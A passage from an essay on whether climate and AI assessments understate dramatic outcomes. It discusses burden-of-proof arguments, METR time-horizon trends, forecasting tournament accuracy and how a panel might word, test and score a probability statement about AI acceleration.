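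In a comment under the article, a reader signing as Stefan replied that such forecasters are exceptions. He argued that people who have lived in a stable world find it hard to imagine a very different one, and that writing by consensus favours the lowest common denominator. Another commenter, Urs Neu, observed that leaving out whatever models can't handle may itself mislead readers about the worst cases. The two sides are close on this point. If the missing processes mostly raise sea level, a range that omits them will be too low, whatever the authors' motives.

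The remedy still depends on the motive. If a panel's estimates are too low because it prefers numbers, it can ask experts to estimate what the models leave out. But if the experts shy away from drama, their estimates will be too low as well.

Brysse and colleagues may also have chosen cases that fit their claim. In the dinosaur debate, for example, scientists came to accept the dramatic theory. A fair sample would include dramatic theories that scientists resisted and that turned out to be wrong. Schmidt mentions several climate disasters that he considers ruled out, including an imminent release of methane large enough to seriously affect the global climate. Scientists who dismiss that idea aren't erring. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that their examples cover only a small part of climate projections, and that projections might lag behind a rapidly changing climate for reasons unrelated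 to scientists' values.

Some critics think the field errs towards too much drama. An essay in Asterisk criticizes researchers for treating RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, as business as usual, even though it assumes a sixfold rise in coal use per person by 2100. The essay is a polemic aimed mainly at campaigners and at studies linking single weather events to climate change, and it cites the IPCC as the more restrained authority. But its complaint about scenarios has some support, since Hausfather and colleagues found that most past projections had overestimated future carbon dioxide levels. Researchers can therefore overestimate future emissions while underestimating the ice's response to them, and these errors may partly cancel out in the published total.

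### Bias or a chosen burden of proof

Caution isn't necessarily a mistake. A court that acquits a defendant who is probably guilty isn't biased if the law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The IPCC could similarly say that it applies a high standard of proof, and that the evidence for rapid ice loss had not yet met it.

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists can't avoid choosing such a standard. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison should require much more evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgments as part of their scientific work.

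On this view, the usual burden of proof needs a justification. It may be reasonable to doubt a surprising theory for years when nothing depends on it. But if people are deciding how high to build a sea wall, wrongly rejecting the theory could do far more harm than wrongly accepting it. Caution could then mean favouring the alarming conclusion, much as engineers design for a heavier load than they expect.

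Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decisions to others. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. The evidence might be good enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but not children. The hypothesis is the same in both cases, but the harm from being wrong about it differs, so no single standard of proof suits every user.

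The same argument applies to a forecast of AI acceleration. In a simple case, a government body should prepare if the probability of acceleration is greater than the cost of preparing divided by the loss that preparation would prevent. A security agency that could prevent a loss 20 times the cost should prepare at any probability above 5%. A labour ministry that could prevent a loss of only three times the cost should wait until the probability passes 33%. If a panel reports a 20% chance, the agency should prepare and the ministry should wait. If the panel reports only whether the evidence for an acceleration is sufficient, at least one of them may make the wrong choice.

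Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists should only report probabilities. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, and so still has to make the same judgment. Defenders of Jeffrey can answer that a person can be 20% confident of rain without first accepting a theory about their own confidence. That fairly describes a private belief, but a panel has to choose what to publish.

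Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revived Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Steele strengthened Rudner's answer by drawing on the difference between private and public decisions, and broadened the argument to cover the forms in which advisers have to report their results. Suppose panel members think the chance of an acceleration is between 28% and 38%. On the IPCC's coarse scale they could choose "unlikely" (0–33%) or "about as likely as not" (33–66%), and their evidence doesn't favour either. They will choose "about as likely as not" if they worry more about complacency, and "unlikely" if they worry more about a false alarm.

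A panel can reduce this problem by printing "28–38%", because the range leaves less room for the members' preferences. It can't remove the problem, since someone still has to decide which evidence to count and how wide to make the range. The IPCC makes the same kind of value judgment when it requires high confidence before authors give a probability, because this assumes that publishing a poorly supported number is worse than publishing none.

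A panel may have good reasons for a high standard of proof, but readers need to know when it has used one. The standard creates a bias when readers mistake the result for a best estimate, as many did with the 2007 sea-level range. Oreskes and Lewandowsky (2015), in *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy*, urged scientists to be "neither conservative nor adventurous" but accurate. For a panel, that means giving its best estimate first and stating separately how much protection against error it recommends.

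### What a fair test would need

To test the thesis fairly, researchers would have to choose the projections before looking at the results. They could take every dated, measurable projection from a set of IPCC reports, including the 1990 report, instead of collecting known failures. They would count closely related quantities together, since five reviews of the same sea-level data amount to roughly one test. They would also separate errors in projecting emissions from errors in projecting the climate's response, as Hausfather and colleagues did.

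A test of this claim would also need a measure of drama that doesn't depend on what happened. People who don't know the outcomes could rate how alarming each projection would have seemed when the IPCC published it. If the claim is right, alarming outcomes should occur more often than reassuring ones to which the IPCC gave the same probability. If outcomes of both kinds occur more often than stated, the IPCC is underconfident in general rather than biased against dramatic projections.

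Testing Schmidt's explanation also requires comparing processes that models could calculate with those they couldn't. An aversion to drama should lower alarming projections in both groups, whereas a preference for numbers should cause problems mainly in the second group and lead assessors to omit reassuring processes as readily as alarming ones.

None of this would show whether authors understate what they believe. To find out, researchers would have to compare the published text with authors' private estimates from before and after discussion, because an author persuaded by a colleague may honestly lower an estimate. Interviews years later can't replace those estimates, since people may misremember what they believed, especially once they know the outcome.

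## Whether AI assessments have understated the pace of progress

Sea-level projections take decades to check, but AI changes so fast that some of what the 2025 and 2026 editions of the *International AI Safety Report* said about the future is already out of date. The most specific projection in the 2026 edition now looks too slow. Forecasters in 2022 also expected too little progress, but some prominent expectations from 2025 were far too high, so the record doesn't show that assessments have consistently understated progress.

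### Five statements from the international reports

Few of the reports' statements about the future are definite enough to check. These five are among the clearest, but the first and last rule out very little.

| Statement | Source | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts variously expect slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress | First edition, January 2025 | Compatible with any result |
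| Capabilities are more likely to keep improving than to plateau | Article on the first Key Update, October 2025 | Correct |
| AI could complete tasks of several hours by 2027, at 80% success | Second edition, February 2026 | Probably reached already |
| AI could complete tasks of several days by 2030, at 80% success | Second edition | On course for 2027 or 2028 |
| A stall, a slowdown, steady progress and acceleration are all plausible by 2030 | Second edition | No stall so far |

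In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that developments had "largely remained consistent with the rapid AI progress trajectories" outlined in the first. They cited better scientific reasoning, more reliable agents and huge investments in data centres. That evidence counts against slow progress, but it fits "rapid" and "extremely rapid" equally well.

The October 2025 statement was slightly risky, since some experts did expect a plateau. In their Transformer article, the report's leaders based it on large gains from techniques that did not require larger training runs, which suggested that developers had more such techniques to find. They were right about the direction of progress but did not say how fast it would be.

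Only the two statements about task length give both a quantity and a date. They were conditional on the existing trend continuing, and the trend sped up, so the projection wasn't, strictly speaking, wrong. But an official who wanted to know when AI might handle a week's work had little else in the chapter to go on, and would have planned for too late a date.

### The seven-month doubling

Bengio and colleagues started from a time horizon of 30 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about tenfold a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the seven-month rate.

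The 27-hour and 30-minute figures are not comparable, though. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators fit a curve for each model showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 27 hours is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%, and the 30 minutes is the length at which it crosses 80%. The gap can be large. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) gives METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5.

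If the same ratio holds for the newest models, a horizon of 27 hours at 50% success corresponds to about five hours at 80%. Under the report's projection, a horizon of thirty minutes in autumn 2025, doubling every seven months, would reach a little under two hours by November 2026. On this rough conversion, the 80% horizon is about two and a half times the projection and has reached "several hours" before 2027. If the ratio were ten, the horizon would be 2.7 hours, about one and a half times the projection.

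"Several days" looks less accurate. If it means three eight-hour working days, a five-hour horizon would need to grow almost fivefold to reach it. That would take about eight months at the new pace. Even if the horizon went back to doubling every seven months, it would take about 16 months and get there in early 2028.

The time horizons are themselves uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, nearly enough to account for the gap between five hours and two hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

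Another problem with doublings is that they aren't equally hard, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026). Fithian used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If that is right, progress since 2025 is more impressive than the same number of doublings in earlier years.

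Much of the faster pace was already visible when Bengio and colleagues wrote. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. The report's leaders wrote in their October article that the 50% horizon had risen from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August, which implies a doubling time of four and a half months at most. Four months later, the second edition projected forward using a doubling time of seven months.

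That choice has some justification. Seven months was the average over six years, and a few months of faster growth can be a blip. The evidence at 80% success was also less clear. The second edition reports that this horizon rose from "under 10 minutes" to half an hour in a year, which is compatible with a doubling time of seven months or a much shorter one. But giving both rates would have taken one more sentence, and would have shown governments that a horizon of "several days" might arrive years earlier.

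### Forecasters' records

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on which the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

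Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. According to Longterm Wiki, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred, and the experts 24.6%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) called it even more surprising than the other results.

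These forecasts were too low even though they came from individuals in a contest that rewarded accuracy, who didn't have to negotiate a text with governments or protect an institution's reputation. Underestimates can therefore arise without any of the pressures that critics blame for them in consensus bodies. However, the AI questions are not many separate tests, because advances in the same family of language models account for most of the scores.

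As in the tournament, superforecasters in the pilot study gave less than half the experts' figure, putting the chance of six years of progress in two at 8% against the experts' 20%. The 2022 tournament is limited evidence for preferring the experts' estimate, because it covered one burst of progress and involved different people. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists further questions that run to 2030, and leaves open how far short-term accuracy predicts accuracy over five to eight years. The institute has since recruited 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, whom it surveys roughly every month. These repeated surveys could show whether experts correct their estimates quickly enough when progress speeds up.

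One well-informed forecaster has had to revise a forecast up and then back down. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest 50% horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and thought it as likely to end below 15 hours as above 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In February METR, where Cotra works, estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra decided that the January forecast was much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours. METR's November estimate was 27 hours, much closer to the January forecast than to the revised one.

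The January forecast now looks good and the correction looks too high, though Cotra had doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure the true figure. The February estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and it came from an older set of tasks. Comparing that estimate with November's 27 hours would give a doubling time of about eight months and make progress appear to have slowed.

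### What Anthropic published and what it believed

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged and made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). METR, which also read the private version of the report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

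The public wording matched the private central estimate, and Brinsa adds that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the wording left out the admission that the true figure might exceed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference mattered because the threshold was a doubling.

This is the clearest case of an AI assessment whose published wording was weaker than its authors' beliefs, because an outsider saw both. The company was reporting on itself and had commercial reasons to care how the sentence read, so the case is weak evidence of how a panel of independent experts would behave.

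Anthropic's previous risk report had a different fault. In February, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models carried a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) accepted this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The supporting staff survey was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it. By November, METR had concluded that a large speed-up was under way.

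### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Progress fell behind its early milestones. A commenter on tdo's post read the scenario's curve as reaching a four-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2025, but the actual horizon was about half an hour. Another commenter noted that the scenario needed a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of August 2025, when the best model scored about 75%.

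The scenario's forecasters came to expect a later date. By August 2026 even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. METR then reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues, who include Kokotajlo, called this level of acceleration "very unexpected" and calculated that it was five months ahead of the original scenario. All of them returned their forecasts to 2027. The scenario had overestimated progress on one measure in 2025 but underestimated it on a different measure in 2026. Its predictions for 2027 cannot be tested yet.

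Greenblatt's expectations also erred in both directions. In early 2025, arguments that time horizons at 50% success could reach eight hours by August seemed reasonable, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. For 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times, well below METR's eventual estimate.

Accurate benchmark results can still lead readers to expect too much. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google published on work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The *AI 2027* curve was more than 110 times either figure. The comparison is loose, since a company's internal figure depends on which tasks its staff hand to AI and how strictly they judge the results.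 But even a large error would leave a wide gap between performance on tidy test problems and performance on ordinary research.

Other tests from late 2026 support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the main findings.

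METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In September, METR (2026) had called Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers but doubted that it could fully automate AI research.

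Developers train models heavily on problems that a computer can check, which may be why progress is fastest there. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. Claiming on this evidence that "AI progress has doubled in speed" would be an overstatement unless the claim were limited to checkable tasks.

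### Why the estimates missed

Surprise explains much of the apparent understatement. METR's finding surprised even Lifland and colleagues, who have no reputation for playing down AI. In June 2026, METR had tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged the model "roughly on-trend" (METR, 2026), but it could not establish how capable the model was because it had run out of sufficiently hard tasks. "Roughly on-trend" may also have referred to a trend that was already steep. Mowshowitz was surprised that others were surprised, pointing out that an Anthropic document had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more six weeks before METR's assessment.

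Surprise can't explain the seven-month doubling time, since the faster figures were public and the report's leaders had cited some of them. Secrecy can't explain it either, because the data that Anthropic withheld concern a speed-up that METR says began in October 2025, only four months before the second edition came out. Secrecy is a bigger problem for the next edition, because much of what METR relied on is redacted or concerns unreleased models.

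Slow publication explains some of the understatement. In late January 2026, days before the second edition appeared, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the update, calculated that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. No writing team could have included this in time. Delay also makes correct figures outdated, because a six-month-old figure is only about a third of the current value when horizons double every 3.6 months.

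The remaining explanations are caution and a preference for established published results. The writers may have chosen the slower rate because the faster one sounded alarming, or because the six-year average came from a full study and the recent rate from a few data points. Either motive would have led them to print "seven months", so we can't tell from the sentence which one they had. The second edition's other choices are just as ambiguous. Its writers used 80% success instead of 50%, which gives shorter horizons, and they warned that the test tasks might overstate progress. Both choices make progress seem slower, but the later studies of real work suggest that the warning was sound.

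Only the August risk report comes with the authors' private estimate, so it is the only case here where readers can distinguish weak wording from a low estimate.

There are also fewer independent cases than there seem to be. The two statements about task length, Cotra's forecasts and much of the argument over *AI 2027* all depend on METR's time horizons. Lifland, Greenblatt and Mowshowitz were reacting to a single METR assessment of one company. Forecasters who share an assumption, such as that a trend will continue or that a boom is coming, will all err in the same direction if it is wrong. Since 2022 there have been perhaps three independent episodes: the rise in test scores up to mid-2025, the boom that some expected in 2025 that didn't come, and the speed-up of 2026. Forecasts were too low in two of them and too high in one, which is about what chance would produce.

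## Drafting, testing and scoring one statement

A panel that wants to warn governments about AI acceleration might start with this draft:

> By 2030, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress is plausible.

The wording follows the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, and almost any expert would sign the statement. But people use "plausible" for very different odds. METR called a threefold acceleration "plausible but unlikely", and its pilot study's AI experts gave it a 20% chance and its superforecasters 8%. In a passage Brinsa quotes, Anthropic privately called it "plausible" that its own speed-up exceeded a factor of two, and the chance of that may have been close to even.

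### The finished statement

With the pilot study's results, the panel could publish this instead:

> There is an 8–20% chance (unlikely) that, before 2029, AI progress will run for two years at three times its earlier pace. Effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would then grow as much in two years as it did from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The range comes from a survey published in August 2025, in which the median estimate was 8% among ten superforecasters and 20% among eight AI experts. The panel has low confidence in this range because the survey was small and nobody has observed an acceleration of this size. If AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18% and the experts' would stay at about 20%. The panel will review the range by 30 June 2027, or within a month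 of AI systems reaching that level.

This version is much longer than the draft, but an official who copies only its first sentence still has the probability, the size of the acceleration and the deadline.

The revised statement replaces "dramatic" with a multiple of a specified measure, relative to a specified baseline. It also changes the date from 2030 to 2029 because the forecasters answered a question about the years before 2029. A later deadline would leave more time for an acceleration, so the panel can't use the forecasters' figures for it.

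The earlier forecast about the Epoch Capabilities Index would be easier to settle, but the pilot study's figures don't apply to it. That forecast requires the score to rise 49 points in two years. After April 2024, the score rose 15.3 points a year. If it rose 1.4 times as fast, it would gain about 43 points in two years, and at 1.9 times, about 58. Those multiples are METR's recent estimates for all developers and for Anthropic alone, respectively. A panel that borrowed "8–20%" for the index would therefore probably understate the chance. If the panel has time to poll its own members, it should use the index and report their figures.

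The revised statement replaces "plausible" with a range, 8% to 20%, followed by a word. "Very unlikely" would be wrong, because on the IPCC's scale that term stops at 10%. The panel also explains where the two ends of the range come from, since a reader might otherwise assume that every survey answer fell within it.

The draft had no confidence level, and under the IPCC's convention a bare "unlikely" implies high confidence. The evidence is too weak to support that. Bengio and colleagues report "minimal empirical understanding" of how AI might speed up its own development. The baseline is uncertain too, because the studies they cite suggest that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year but are consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. Over six years, twofold gains multiply to 64 and sixfold gains to nearly 47,000, so judges in 2029 could disagree by a factor of more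 than 700 about how much growth the two years have to match.

METR's later work on Anthropic does not remove these doubts. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. However, it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A panel that relies on confidential data could add a similar table to its traceable account, so that readers at least know what kind of evidence they can't see.

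Readers can watch for this condition, which AI systems do not appear to have met yet. According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 tests did not settle how far progress on tasks that a computer can check carries over to work such as choosing a research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who contributed to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the more creative tests but said a fuller understanding needed much more work. The panel would have to name the projects and the judges in advance, or members could argue for months about whether AI had passed.

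The review date is early because forecasts about AI go out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Participants predicted the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

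At each review, the panel should ask the same people again. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with 264 experts and superforecasters, who rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale twice, nine months apart. The experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39, which a change in membership can't explain because the same people answered both times. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that estimates can become anchored on earlier versions, so members should write down their new figures before seeing the old ones. A panel publishing the statement in December 2026 would need to start with a repeat round, because the survey behind the statement predates METR's findings on Anthropic.

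### What the figures mean for someone who must act

Suppose a ministry can take a precaution that costs 10 and averts a loss of 80 if the acceleration comes. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of acceleration is above 12.5%, which is the cost divided by the loss. The ministry should therefore act if the probability is 20%, when it can expect to avert a loss of 16, but wait if it is 8%, when it can expect to avert only 6.4.

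The IPCC's "unlikely" covers both figures, so a minister who has only the word can't tell which side of 12.5% the panel is on. A single pooled number would show this, but the answer could depend on the pooling formula. The plain average of 14% and the log-odds average of 13% both support acting, while the extremized figure of 5% supports waiting.

The panel prints both medians so that the ministry can see that its decision depends on which group it trusts. If the ministry takes a weighted average, it should act whenever it gives the experts at least three eighths of the weight. Once AI systems outperform researchers on month-long projects, the two figures become 20.5% and 18%. Both are above 12.5%, so the ministry should then act whichever group it trusts. A ministry that prefers the superforecasters' 8% could wait until AI systems reach that point, provided it would still have time to put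 the precaution in place.

The calculation assumes that the acceleration always causes the loss and that the precaution always prevents it. If only half of such accelerations would cause the loss, the threshold doubles to 25%, and waiting is the better choice on both groups' figures. METR's two groups disagreed strongly about what an acceleration would do to society, so the ministry needs a separate estimate of how likely one is to cause the loss. A precaution such as better computer security may also be useful even without an acceleration. If those other benefits are worth 4, the net cost falls to 6, the threshold falls to 7.5%, and acting is the better choice on both figures.

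### A test on readers

Before publication, the panel should test the statement on officials and journalists who had no part in writing it. Officials have to act on it, and many other people will read only the journalists' accounts of it. Newsroom America, for example, reported METR's assessment as a claim that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled but attributed only perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

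The panel can place the statement in an ordinary briefing of a few pages and randomly give some readers the weak draft instead. Each reader then answers these questions:

1. What probability did the panel mean?
2. What probability would you give yourself?
3. Would you pay for a precaution that costs 10 and averts a loss of 200? Of 80? Of 30?
4. Does "low confidence" mean that the event is improbable, that the evidence is weak, or both?

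The second question shows whether a reader misread the statement or disagrees with it. In the third, a loss of 200 puts the threshold at 5%, below both groups' figures, so a reader who accepts the statement should pay. A loss of 30 puts it at 33%, above both figures, so the reader should not pay. With a loss of 80, either answer is defensible, and the reader's reasons will show whether they noticed that the groups disagree. Journalists should also write a one-sentence news item, which the panel can check for the size of the acceleration and the deadline.

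The fourth question guards against readers of the AI statement mistaking weak evidence for a low probability. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a paper on how well language models communicate risk, describes a similar mistake that caused public alarm in 2015, when the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified processed meat as a Group 1 carcinogen. The agency was judging whether processed meat can cause cancer, but many people took the label as a measure of how much it raises the risk. The paper also notes that people who are less comfortable with numbers often misinterpret them, and that even doctors struggle with risk estimates. The panel shouldn't assume that officials will understand "8–20%" just because it is a number.

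Wording can also change what people do without changing the probability they report. *Words or Numbers? How Framing Uncertainties Affects Risk Assessment* (2025) describes an experiment designed to isolate that effect. The researchers randomly gave participants either an IPCC phrase or a number, then focused on those in the verbal group who took the phrase to mean that number. A panel could likewise compare officials who were given "8–20%" with officials who were given a phrase and took it to mean 8–20%. The results would need some caution, because people who read a phrase as intended may differ from other readers in ways that also affect their decisions.

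The panel must set the pass mark before it sees any answers, or the drafters will be tempted to accept any result. A reasonable rule would require at least 40 of 50 readers to give a probability between 8% and 20% on the first question, and at least 40 to answer the fourth correctly. No established standard requires 80%, but it is attainable, since 82% of best estimates fell inside the official range when Wintle and colleagues put that range in the sentence. Fifty readers are enough to catch a bad draft. On either question, a statement that 90% of such readers understand would pass about 99% of the time, while one that only 60% understand would pass about once in 450 tries.

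The United Nations has six official languages, so a UN panel would need 300 readers. Each version has to pass separately, because pooling the answers could hide one bad translation, such as one in which "unlikely" had become "impossible", as once happened with the IPCC's Chinese terms. When a version fails, the translators should revise it and test it on new readers, because the first group will have learned from the questions what the panel meant.

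The AI panel can use the same test to settle some smaller choices. Mastrandrea and colleagues point out that people react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest that authors consider giving both. The panel could add "and an 80–92% chance that it will not". That might make the statement more neutral, or it might draw readers' attention to the event not happening, as "unlikely" does. The panel could also compare "8–20% (unlikely)" with "8–20% (a small chance)", since the published experiments tested those two phrases without a range.

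### Strengthening the wording to offset misreading

If the test shows that officials dismiss the statement, someone on the panel may suggest a term that implies a higher probability. "About as likely as not" would get more attention than "unlikely". For a reassuring finding, the panel might choose a term that implies a lower probability. Readers take "very unlikely" to mean something like 33%, so to bring their estimates closer to the truth, the panel might call an 8% chance "exceptionally unlikely".

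A respectable argument for this is that authors are responsible for the beliefs they can foresee creating, as well as for the literal meaning of their words. If they know that most readers will take a term to mean 33% and use it for 8% anyway, a table defining the term doesn't fully excuse them.

But no single adjustment suits every reader. An official who looks up "about as likely as not" will find 33–66% and may pay for a precaution that makes sense only above 30%, although no group in the survey gave a median above 20%. An adjustment that works in English may be too large or too small in Chinese. Printing the range beside the stronger word would reveal the mismatch, so the panel would be tempted to omit the range, even though it helps readers understand the estimate more than the word does. Officials would also learn to discount the panel's language and would keep doing so when members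 did mean 50%.

Stronger words would also damage the panel's calibration record. Suppose members correctly give each of twenty events a 20% chance but call them all "about as likely as not". About four of the events will happen, but anyone who scores the panel by its published scale will expect seven to thirteen and conclude that the panel exaggerates.

The panel has better remedies that don't change what the words mean. It can put the number earlier in the statement, add a sentence on what an acceleration would do, or choose a phrase that draws attention to the possibility that the event will happen, if its list defines that phrase. It can also adopt Budescu's proposal and redefine the whole scale to match ordinary usage, as long as it publishes the new definitions before using them.

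Members may also want stronger wording because they think forecasters underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives an example. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A member who finds such cases persuasive should raise their own probability and explain why. The panel's number then changes openly, and the word changes only if the number crosses a boundary.

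That member should also check how large the miss was. According to a note at the end of the institute's article, GPT-5.2's 33% came from solving 5 of 15 problems. Earlier models had solved only one problem each but three between them, so GPT-5.2 solved just two that no earlier model had.

### Scoring the statement

Once the deadline passes, the panel can give its forecast a Brier score, the same squared error that Friedman and colleagues used. An event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. A forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, if the event happens, and (0.2 − 0)², or 0.04, if it doesn't. The worst possible score is 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

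Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the average score over many such forecasts is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster can change only the first term, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A member who believes 20% but says 35% to get governments' attention should expect to score 0.0225 worse than if they had said 20%.

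The AI statement contains a range, so the panel has to decide beforehand which number to score. Scoring the two medians separately makes sense. If the acceleration happens, the experts score 0.64 and the superforecasters 0.85. If it doesn't, they score 0.04 and 0.006. One group will do better either way, but a single event can't show which group is better calibrated.

Someone also has to decide whether the event happened, and in one recent case the score depends almost entirely on that decision. In August 2026, the most aggressive model-based forecast by Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November at less than 4%. They later calculated from METR's report that the speed-up was 1.7. If that is right, the event happened and the forecast scores at least 0.92, close to the worst possible score. But METR also said that a total speed-up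 of 1.3 would not surprise it, and AI's share of that would be only about 1.2. In that case the event did not happen, and the forecast scores less than 0.002.

When no measurement can settle a claim, experts may have to vote on it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely it was that more than half of its survey panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed before 2100. An assessment panel could likewise appoint experts now to vote in January 2029 on whether effective compute had grown enough. However, a forecaster who expects the judges to be slow to recognise an acceleration will give a lower probability than one who considers only the acceleration itself.

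The panel should also keep to its scoring date. By March 2026, Cotra considered a January forecast for the end of the year much too conservative, but the estimate behind that judgment was very uncertain and nearly ten months remained. A conditional forecast may never be scored. If developers deliberately slow down, for example, nobody will be able to say whether Lifland and colleagues were right to expect AI systems that could replace human AI researchers in 2027.

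### A calibration test

A panel needs many forecasts to check whether events it gives a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. Suppose it publishes twenty independent statements at that probability. If the panel is well calibrated, about four should come true, and the number would fall between two and six about 84% of the time. Nine or more would come true only about 1% of the time, so that result would be good evidence that the panel understates probabilities.

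Fewer than nine would not clear the panel, because the test often misses real understatement:

| How often the panel's "20%" events really happen | Chance that nine or more of twenty come true |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1% |
| 30% | 11% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 75% |

Even a panel whose "20%" events happened 40% of the time would escape detection more than half the time. With a hundred statements, the panel could treat thirty or more events happening as a sign of miscalibration. A well-calibrated panel would reach that threshold about 1% of the time, while one whose "20%" events happened 30% of the time would reach it slightly more than half the time.

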